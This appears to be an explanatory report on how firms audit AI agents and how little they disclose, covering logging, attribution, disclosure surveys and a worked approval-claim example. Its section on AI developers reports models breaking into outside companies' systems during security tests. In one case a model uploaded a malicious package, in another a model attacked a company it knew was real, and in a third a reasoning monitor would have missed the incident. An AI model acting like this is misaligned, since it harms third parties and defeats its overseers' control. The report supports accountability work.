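# Do companies publish how they audit their AI agents? The state of disclosure and what a credible account contains

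## What auditing an AI agent means, and who gets to see the result

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending an email, editing a file or issuing a payment. Auditing an agent means using records to check its actions over a period against a stated policy, and reaching a finding. Companies that use agents often state that they log and oversee them, but they may not review the logs or publish the results of an audit. A published account is a public document in which an organisation says how it audits its agents and what it found.

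Suppose a firm's document agent has access to a folder of case papers, and staff ask it to summarise them and email documents to an outside lawyer. The agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, who reports it. A manager then asks what happened, whether the email broke the firm's policy and who was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask the same three questions about a similar email and judge that in most deployed agent systems nobody could answer them with confidence. Their measurements come from open-source projects, so the judgement is less secure for commercial products, which may have audit systems that public code does not show. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a document-agent version of the case with invented records.

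Several organisations had a part in that email. A developer trained the model. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness runs it, calls the email tool for it and usually writes the record of the run. A platform seller offers the model and harness together as a product. The firm, as deployer, uses that product on its own papers under its own rules.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes a commercial example. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, HubSpot the platform seller and the customer the deployer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the product, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A manager at such a customer might need records from all three companies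 to answer the questions about one email. An AI developer that uses agents in its own research is in a simpler position because it fills every role and holds most of the records itself.

### From a log to an assurance engagement

A log is a stored record of an agent's actions. For the misdirected email, an entry might give the time, the tool, the recipient and the attachment. The manager can learn most of what happened from that. To judge whether the email broke policy, the manager also needs to know what the policy was that day and whether anyone had approved the recipient, and logs often leave approvals out.

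Monitoring means watching agent actions as they happen, or soon after, to catch problems. A filter that held every email to an unfamiliar address might have stopped this one. Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal but deny that it replaces a later check. Somebody still has to explain why the filter blocked one action, what happened in the actions it let through, and who overrode it. Some people would instead put all their effort into monitoring, because they think preventing harm matters more than explaining it.

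An audit looks back over a period. The firm would compare the emails its agent sent outside the company in March, including those nobody complained about, with the approval rule and reach a finding about the month. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition in the international standard ISO 55001, which describes an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets set criteria. The definition allows an organisation to audit itself (a first-party audit) or be audited by outside parties, so a company can truthfully say that it audits its agents even if no outsider has examined them.

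An assurance engagement is a professional check of a company's statement by an independent practitioner, ending in a written conclusion. It differs from other checks in its audience. Under the Australian standard, excerpted in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), the conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the matter. For example, a firm might state that every external email in March met its policy, and the practitioner would test that statement for the benefit of the firm's clients.

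Even a company with ample means can have the logs it needs and still be far from finishing an audit. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that two months later OpenAI teams were still sifting internal logs and finding earlier cases they had not known about. One person briefed on the matter put the count at roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising. OpenAI said the review would take months. Outside researchers found many of the incidents before the company did.

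Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which a firm reaches when an auditor can tell whether the agent kept to the rules and, if it broke them, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable when it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a finding. Auditing is the process of reconstructing events and checking them. They break auditability into five dimensions, from whether the record captures each action to whether anyone could have altered it, and they argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. But an auditable system may still go unaudited, because a firm can keep excellent records and never open them. Nian and colleagues tested parts of their scheme separately and have not yet taken a deployed system through a full audit to a finding.

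### Why agents are harder to audit than ordinary software

An auditor of payroll software can test the program, then confirm that the company ran the same version all year. This works because the program follows steps a programmer fixed in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes how an agent given the same request twice may call different tools in a different order, backtrack after a failure, or split the task in ways the user did not foresee. An auditor therefore learns less from tests and settings. An agent's configuration might show that it could email any address in the world, but only the record of a run shows whom it emailed.

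Agents also act under people's accounts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls agents "account-level proxies" when they read, fill in forms and draft messages inside a user's own account with that user's permission. If an agent works in an employee's account, the mail server may record the employee's name whichever of them sent the message. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, requires the record to distinguish the agent from the user it acts for. Even a record that does so has limits. In Zhao's version of the case, the chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account before the email went out, but that entry does not establish what the employee understood or meant to approve.

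An agent may pass part of a task to a second agent, which runs an add-on from another company, which calls an outside service. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records the second agent's call but omits which agent started the task and how the add-on was chosen. An auditor reading it would see who carried out the last step but couldn't trace it back to the person or agent that initiated it. The same information is lost when a coordinating agent keeps only a summary of what its helpers did. *SARC* points out that an entry such as "the agent decided X" then no longer shows whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it alone.

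Mishra and Sharad turn this into a proof that standard logs cannot, in general, show which permission an action fell under. Suppose one employee asks the document agent to send papers to the outside lawyer while a colleague asks the same agent to prepare a note for the press. The log shows the agent reading a file and then emailing it to a newspaper. If no entry records which request each action served, the log would look the same whether the agent misused the lawyer's papers or did what the colleague had asked. The six-entry example in their paper divides the same way under both of the readings they propose, but the proof does not depend on it. Timestamps cannot settle which request an action served, because the two jobs overlap. The system has to attach the permission to each action when it happens. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis business, and propose a product-like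 remedy, but their logical point holds without it.

People outside the company are in an even worse position. The recipient of the misdirected email can see the harm but cannot trace it to the account that ran the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron and Gressel, 2026) calls this problem agent attribution. Its method is to plant distinctive text in material the agent will read, then ask the company that hosts the model to search its session logs from a short period for that text. Chocron and Gressel report that this reliably links agents to sessions, but it depends on the host agreeing to search, since only the host has the logs.

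### Who gets to see the result

Much of the evidence that would explain an agent's behaviour is sensitive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that incident reports draw largely on public data, which leaves out evidence such as an agent's browser history or written reasoning. The paper lists activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools among the information an investigator could use. A firm cannot simply post its email log on its website, but it can choose among several degrees of openness. The table applies these to the document agent, using invented figures.

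| Level of openness | Who can read it | What the firm would release |
|---|---|---|
| Kept inside the company | Staff and management | Nothing; the finding goes to the head of compliance |
| Shown to a regulator | A public authority | The audit file, perhaps with log entries |
| Shown to customers under a confidentiality agreement | Clients who sign | A report that clients may read but not pass on |
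| Described in public without figures | Anyone | "We log all emails our agent sends and review them regularly" |
| Described in public with figures | Anyone | "In March our agent sent 4,000 external emails. We checked 400 and found three without approval" |
| Checked by an outsider whose report is public | Anyone | The outsider's own report, with its scope, method and finding |

Three breaches in 400 emails is a rate of 0.75%. If the firm drew the 400 at random, the best estimate for the whole month is about 30 emails sent without approval. With these figures, a client can decide whether that is tolerable, ask what happened in the three cases, and compare March with April. A client couldn't estimate a breach rate from the sentence about regular reviews, which would be equally true of a firm that read two emails a quarter.

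The table is ordered by who can read the result, not by quality. An internal audit that no outsider sees may be more thorough than anything public, and a regulator may see raw records that no published report would include. An outsider's public report may also be narrow in scope. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack and took no payment from OpenAI for it. The investigation concentrated on one week, 7 to 13 July, and left out earlier incidents from training, as well as OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. It studied a single incident, whereas an audit would have checked a period of agent activity against a policy. Over the same months, OpenAI kept its wider review of its logs inside the company. Two people familiar with that process described it to Seetharaman and colleagues as locked down and shaped by lawyers.

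### A logging feature and an audit practice

A lot of the public material about agent oversight comes from platform sellers and describes what a product can record, not what a deployer does with the record. If the document agent's seller publishes a manual explaining that the product logs every email with its recipient and attachment, a reader learns that the firm could have checked its March emails, but not whether it switched the log on, who reads it, or what they found. A firm that checks a sample every week and a firm that has never opened the log could both have bought the same product with the same manual.

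Approval settings show the same gap. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot's agents need human approval to act by default, but the customer can remove that requirement, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Even if the seller documents the default accurately, a reader can't tell whether a person approved anything at a particular customer. More generally, sellers of agent-building platforms tend to make safeguards optional for the customer.

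European law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, systems it classes as high-risk must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The article requires the ability to record but, as Zhao notes, does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as the claim that a person approves every external email.

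For many of the business agents they surveyed, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor an individual run.

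## What companies have published so far

Companies have published very little about checking what their agents did, though they publish a lot about AI in general. Firms that sell agent products document features and security certificates but rarely release safety results. Firms that use agents publish AI strategies and lists of risks, but the headline figures in the large surveys of those documents don't cover agent audits. The fullest public accounts of agent actions come from AI developers. They published several of these between July and September 2026, after models under test had broken into other companies' systems.

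The evidence is uneven. Staufer's team read public material on 30 products by hand. For deployers, researchers used language models to analyze thousands of annual reports and web pages, which covers many firms but gives little detail about any one. The developers' accounts are individual posts and press statements, so they can be compared only on what each company chose to include.

### Sellers of agent products

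Staufer and colleagues published their index in February 2026. They started with 95 candidate products found by AI research tools and kept those that could carry out several steps alone, were open to the public and needed no software engineering by the customer. A product also needed some sign of prominence, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 that remained were 13 platforms for automating business tasks, 12 chat applications with tools, and 5 agents that operate a browser or a device.

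For each product, the team filled in 45 fields from documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents, without testing the agents. At least two people looked at every entry, and the companies then had four weeks to correct the results. About a quarter of the companies replied, and only four sent substantive comments. The index marks missing information as "None found", which means that trained readers searched without finding it and that the company, given the chance, usually did not point them to anything. The company may still have practices it hasn't published. The index uses "None" only for confirmed absence.

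Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 about safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). Business platforms lacked information in 69 of 104 safety fields (66%), browser agents in 24 of 40 (60%) and chat applications in 42 of 96 (44%). Sellers differed widely, with information in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in one each for the products of Manus and Moonshot AI.

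The fields on monitoring matter more than the total to a deployer who wants to audit an agent. Ten of the 30 products showed the user a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user reached a usage limit. Four products that can run by themselves, including HubSpot's, had no documented way to stop a run. A seller may keep fuller logs on its own servers than it shows to customers, but customers can't plan an audit around undocumented records.

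Far more products documented compliance standards than safety test results. All but five documented at least one standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover a company's security controls. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Twenty-five disclosed no internal safety results, and the team found documented outside testing for only three.

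HubSpot holds SOC 2 certification, and the security firm PacketLabs tested its agent product by trying to break into it. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether the test went well. The certification still has some value for a customer worried about stolen data. It is much less useful to a manager who wants to know whether agents send files to the wrong people, because an agent can do that while every security control works as designed.

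Outsiders who deal with an agent get even less information. Only seven of the 30 products published the stable identifiers and network addresses that would let a website owner recognise the agent in the site's logs. Six used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI, and business platforms generally left that to their customers. A company may therefore have a good record of a strange request and still not know that an agent made it.

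These numbers cover only the agents in the index. It leaves out agents that companies build for their own use and specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents. A bank's in-house agent for handling payments would not appear, even if the bank had written a lot about it. Staufer and colleagues judge that the agents AI developers run internally are much more opaque than the products they could study.

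The second gap is that the index records only the position on 31 December 2025. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much use has changed since then, based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. In December 2025, 21.5% of the text OpenRouter processed belonged to responses that ended with the model calling a tool. By September 2026 the share was 76.8%, and the monthly volume of such text had grown about 66-fold. OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and its users may take up agents faster than most. Even so, a seller's documentation from 2025 describes a product that customers used far less at the time, and some sellers have surely rewritten theirs. The index's count for a named product therefore needs checking against the current manual before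 it is quoted.

### Companies that put agents to work

Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with AI agents. To judge such a company's disclosure, a reader would want to know which agent actions it records, how many it reviews, who reviews them and what the reviewers found. No survey of companies that use agents reports these answers company by company. Existing surveys measure related things, and they give a fair idea of how much detail companies tend to give when they write about AI.

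*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The sample leans towards large employers and industries where AI poses more risk to workers. The researchers used a language model to extract answers from each company's annual and sustainability reports, responsible-AI pages, and security and privacy policies, and recorded an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could also review their entries and add to them, so some answers come from the companies directly and not from public documents.

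In that sample, 43.7% of companies communicate an AI strategy and 40% report that a board or committee oversees AI. Fewer report measures closer to daily work. About 31% report a team or other resource for AI governance, 15.4% say they can trace the ethical impact of an AI system to a responsible person or organisation, and 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Only 2.7%, or about 80 companies, report a formal registry of their AI models.

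The registry figure matters for audits because a firm with no list of its AI systems doesn't know how many actions they take in total, so it can't say what share it has checked. A registry lists models, but an auditor needs a list of agents with the accounts and tools each one can use. Some of the 80 companies may also have such a list.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 836 companies report some kind of AI impact assessment, meaning a study of the harm a system might do. Of these, 28.7% also report a human-oversight policy. The other roughly 600 companies report that they look for possible harm, but not that anyone is responsible for stepping in when it occurs. Staff complaints might also reveal agent errors, but only 2.3% of the full sample showed evidence of an internal channel for complaints about AI.

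These percentages could understate actual practice because the language model excluded any statement that needed interpretation, so a company with a clumsily worded oversight policy would count as having none. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO therefore describe the remaining 87.6% as companies that either do not specify whether they have an oversight policy or state that they have none. The percentages could also overstate practice, because a company can adopt a human oversight policy and still give its reviewer too many approvals to check properly, such as two thousand a day. Resources also explain part of the pattern, as 16.4% of the largest companies report an independent AI ethics resource, compared with 6% of the smallest.

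Company filings are a second source, and a stricter one, because directors answer for what they contain. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of US companies whose annual filing mentions AI at least once rose from 12.97% in 2020 to 50.60% in 2024. The average number of AI-related sentences in those filings nearly doubled, to 9.27. Thomson Reuters reports that AI disclosure among S&P 500 companies rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The two counts must define disclosure differently, because the paper found AI mentioned in 34.9% of all annual filings for 2023, and the country's largest companies are unlikely to have mentioned it only a third as often.

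S&P 500 companies mention AI in their filings more often than they used to, but a smaller share of those mentions describe actual use. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) searched 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025 and found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan used a language model to identify the passages in which a company said it was already using AI for a particular purpose, then corrected the model's count with a sample of 1,000 human-annotated passages. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per 100 filings grew 6.3-fold, while the number describing actual use grew 3.3-fold, so their share of all AI passages fell from 25.76% to 13.45%.

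Roughly six in seven recent passages do not say that the company uses an AI system, which it would have to disclose before it could explain how it checks one. Those passages can still be informative, because Karasan's category of use excludes warnings about real risks and descriptions of how the board supervises AI. Companies are telling investors more about actual use than before, but the number of passages about it grew more slowly than the total, so their share fell. The share also fell in annual reports alone, by 11.29 percentage points. The stated margins of error do not account for mistakes by the annotator, and an AI-assisted review later changed some of the annotations.

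Some evidence suggests that mentions of AI agents in filings follow real exposure to them. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each US company's share price moved with weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter. Companies one standard deviation more exposed were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in a filing over the next six months. The effect is small, and a single sentence counts as a mention. Still, the result suggests that firms where agents are already changing the business are a good place to start looking for accounts of agent oversight.

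Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to examine 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Jaworski and Sutton also graded how concrete each mention was. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" gets the lowest grade because it could appear in any report. A statement that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance duties gets the middle grade. For the top grade, a company has to describe a specific mechanism and add concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

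In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI risk, and 67 of them, or 4.3% of all reports that year, earned the top grade. Most of the rest only named an area of risk. The top grade also requires much less than a credible account of an audit does. One of Jaworski and Sutton's examples of a top-grade disclosure is from a company that set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a certain date. An investor can learn the budget and deadline from this, but not what the three systems did or whether a person checked.

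Reports outside those 67 could also contain an account of agent checks. Each report received the most common grade among its risk passages, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones would not raise its grade. The keyword search would also miss a company that wrote about its "intelligent systems" without using a recognised AI term. Jaworski and Sutton used software to score passages for signs of agents in use, but they did not analyse the scores because nobody had tested their accuracy for such a rare category. One person labelled the passages they used to check the method, all of which came from large companies.

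Almost no company reported that its AI had caused harm. The software flagged harm in seven of the 9,821 reports. When Jaworski and Sutton read the flagged passages, they found actual AI-caused incidents in four of them. They think the number is low because companies report incidents elsewhere, not because incidents are rare. The events of summer 2026 support this view, since they became public through blog posts and newspapers.

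The table sets the four questions about a deployer's agents beside the nearest thing that these surveys measured.

| What a reader would want to know | Nearest measure | Result | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent actions does the company record? | Companies reporting a registry of AI models (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO) | 2.7% of 2,972 | Whether the list includes agents, and whether anyone logs their actions |
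| How many does it review? | None | No figure | Everything |
| Who reviews them? | Companies reporting a policy of human oversight (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO) | 12.4% of 2,972 | Whether the person reviews actions, and how often |
| What did they find? | Annual reports describing an AI-caused incident (Jaworski and Sutton) | 4 of 9,821 | Findings that were minor, or that the company published elsewhere |

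Some deployers may have published audits of their agents outside their annual filings, where the surveys would have missed them. A bank might have described one on its engineering blog, for example. But since about one UK report in 23 contains anything concrete about AI risk, accounts with sample sizes and error counts are probably rare. A search for one should cover a company's technical pages as well as its annual report.

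For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, Provision 29 of the 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards that apply the Code to declare whether their material internal controls have worked effectively. Companies whose year ends in December will make their first declarations in 2027. Jaworski and Sutton think this may push companies to make firmer statements about AI controls in their annual reports. However, the provision does not mention agents, and it leaves out AIM, London's market for smaller companies, where 6.4% of reports mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 57.8% on the main market.

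### AI developers

AI developers are better placed than retailers to audit their agents and publish the results, because they hold the agents' records and employ people who can read them. In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it reviews its own coding agents. The other detailed accounts from that year came after something had gone wrong.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic also urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. The break-ins had happened earlier in the year and gone undetected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), even though Anthropic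 already had the logs that recorded them.

On 31 August, Anthropic published a further post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and promised a deeper analysis. That analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, appeared in September. It is the most useful of the three for readers interested in audits, because in it Anthropic gives the size of the search and admits that the first search had failed.

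The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts (complete records of a model's run) in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test. The AI agent that Anthropic relied on for the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. The July post had reported three incidents, and its readers had no way to find out about the fourth.

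Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many tests unrelated to security, and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

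This is a very large review, but three features limit what an outsider can conclude from it. The first pass looked only for internet access, so it would have missed an agent that, for example, deleted files on an internal machine. The finding does not cover cases milder than the four. And Anthropic's list of what it searched ends with "and more", so readers can't tell what share of all its agent runs the 481 million represent.

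The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but a weak test of the method. A method with an even chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A stronger test would plant many invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search found.

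Anthropic also changed its conclusions about the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because a misconfigured test environment had left the internet open and Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. After re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and studying the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models themselves were at fault, because they had read evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. "In retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims," Anthropic wrote about its July account of what Claude believed.

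The assessment contains other unflattering results. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. One new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Companies seldom volunteer facts like these, and including them makes the more reassuring parts of the document easier to believe.

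Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its account. The account omits an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own testing of Mythos 5. It also covers the fourth incident in less depth than the others, although Anthropic's preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe. Anthropic describes its colour-coded ratings of each model's conduct as subjective. It released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that case. For the other cases, they depend on Anthropic's summary or on METR, which has agreed to investigate separately.

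Meta's disclosure was much shorter. The news site The Information broke the story, and Meta then confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). The confirmation came on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to the spokesperson's explanation, reproduced on software developer Willison's weblog (2026), the testing company Irregular had misconfigured a test and so given one of Meta's models internet access. The model, Muse Spark, exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, told NPR listeners that the statement was "very brief and vague". Meta did not name the company its model had entered.

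Google's disclosure came last, on 18 September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, notes that Google confirmed the incident after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that Google had been one of the only AI laboratories yet to disclose a lapse. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model mistook the three for authorised targets and stopped once it determined that they were real companies, and that no damage resulted. Google also said that it had made sure the companies knew and had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures.

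| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the incidents became public | Its own posts, from 30 July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure | A press report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August 2026 | A press report, which Google confirmed on 18 September 2026 |
| Outside organisations entered, by the company's account | Three in the July post; a further incident added in September | One, unnamed | Three, unnamed |
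| Records searched | About 141,000 transcripts, then about 481 million | No figure in the quoted statement | No figure in the quoted statement |
| Explanation | Misconfigured test, and faults in the models' own conduct | Misconfigured test | Model took real systems for authorised targets; not misalignment |
| Evidence released | One full transcript | None in the press accounts | None in the press accounts |

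The two companies disagree most sharply over whether the model was at fault. Google does not consider what Gemini did to be misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google may be right, since the incidents differed and Gemini reportedly stopped by itself. But Anthropic also began with a mostly operational explanation, and abandoned it after weeks of studying the transcripts. Xinhua's account of Google's statement mentions no comparable analysis, and outsiders can't do one without the transcripts. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first count was wrong even though it had searched 141,000 records in good faith, so a figure of one or three with no description of the search deserves even less confidence.

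A short statement to a reporter is a different kind of document from a research post, and Meta or Google may have done a thorough review without publishing it. Publishing early also has drawbacks, and Anthropic attributed its July mistakes partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Still, readers were better off with a quick account that Anthropic later corrected than with four months of silence.

In its 2026 responsible-AI report, Google writes that it monitors products after launch with "a combination of automated systems and human reviews", and that this includes studying log data. The passage is about improving Google's models and the misuse of its consumer products, and it gives no count of logs read or problems found.

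Some US politicians want to make disclosure mandatory. A letter about the Meta incident, which the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released in August, called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. The proposed duty would cover tests of the most advanced models, but not a law firm's document agent or even the agents that a developer's own staff use to write code.

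The nearest thing to a commitment so far is a voluntary one from Anthropic, which says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. Regular reports would be a real change because they would cover ordinary months, which accounts written only after a disaster leave out. They would also need a stated scope for each test, which was missing from all four prompts in these incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was in scope. The company was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Without a stated scope, reviewers also had to decide afterwards what the model should have known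 to leave alone.

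## Writing a claim about an agent so that it can be checked

Companies' public statements about their agents often lack a stated scope, as did the prompts in Anthropic's security tests. Someone trying to check "every action is logged" or "a person approves every external email" would not know which actions count, what dates the claim covers, or which records to open.

Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing* (2025), a post about the data platform behind the company's business apps, contains the sentence "Every update by an AI agent is logged". According to the post, administrators can also turn auditing on for their environment, set a period after which the system deletes audit records, and delete a single table's logs to save storage. A customer that makes the same claim about its own agents may therefore be wrong, depending on its settings.

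Even a detailed statement about human approval may not show whether a person approved a particular action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its agent to ask the user before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. OpenAI considers the first figure an underestimate because of limitations in the test. Few sellers publish figures like these, but the figures describe test runs, so a deployer can't use them to show that a person approved the emails its own agent sent in March.

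### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when its author has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and the claim must name who writes each one, because a record is only as trustworthy as the people and systems that could have changed it. Zhao adapted these conditions from those accountants check before accepting an assurance engagement.

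The author has to specify all four before anyone reads a record. Otherwise a firm that finds an awkward email can decide that the policy never covered it. The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it names no policy that an action could break.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The records contradict the claim if they show that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something was missing, such as a permission, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The records support the claim if there is evidence that they include every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

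The third verdict, undecidable, predates AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes an algorithm for checking privacy rules against incomplete logs, in which each basic fact is true, false or unknown. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns the rest for an auditor to check when more information arrives. An undecidable verdict is similarly useful if it names the missing record, because the firm then knows to keep that record next month.

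A control that runs before an action can block it when evidence is missing, whereas an auditor who reviews the action afterward can only report the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that returns "unknown" when it can't fully trace where a file came from. In the configuration they tested, the monitor blocks an unknown action just as it blocks a violation.

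### One claim and five sets of evidence

Zhao applies the definition to the document agent from the opening example. The case is hypothetical, and Zhao wrote its records for teaching without running an agent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Version 3 of its policy P-7 requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues and records. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. One grant may list several documents for one recipient.

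The auditable version of the statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, each write a log that is relevant to this statement.

This claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of such an email without affecting the verdict. The new version is still an improvement because readers can now see the omission. A firm that publishes the narrow claim should print the original sentence beside it.

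Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any domain, though its task involves one outside lawyer, and that someone set up an approval step. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true.

The auditor has all three logs for an email sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that an employee had approved that grant for the same recipient and hash, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with its own matching hash. This email met the policy, but to confirm the claim about the month, the auditor still has to find the same match for every other delivery.

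On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface, under the employee's account, but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering the email. The email therefore broke P-7, and this one exception contradicts the claim about March.

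For another email, the agent's log records no grant and lacks an identifier to link it to entries elsewhere, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The remaining records don't show whether an employee approved the email. Zhao calls the case undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. More generally, Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, however many events the log holds.

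In the last set of evidence, the agent's log has a valid signature and a valid hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but whether the agent committed a breach is undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

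### Approval by confirmation and approval by grant

An employee apparently clicked "yes" before the email to the press address went out, but the email still counts as unapproved. Most approval statements don't distinguish between clicking "yes" and approving an action.

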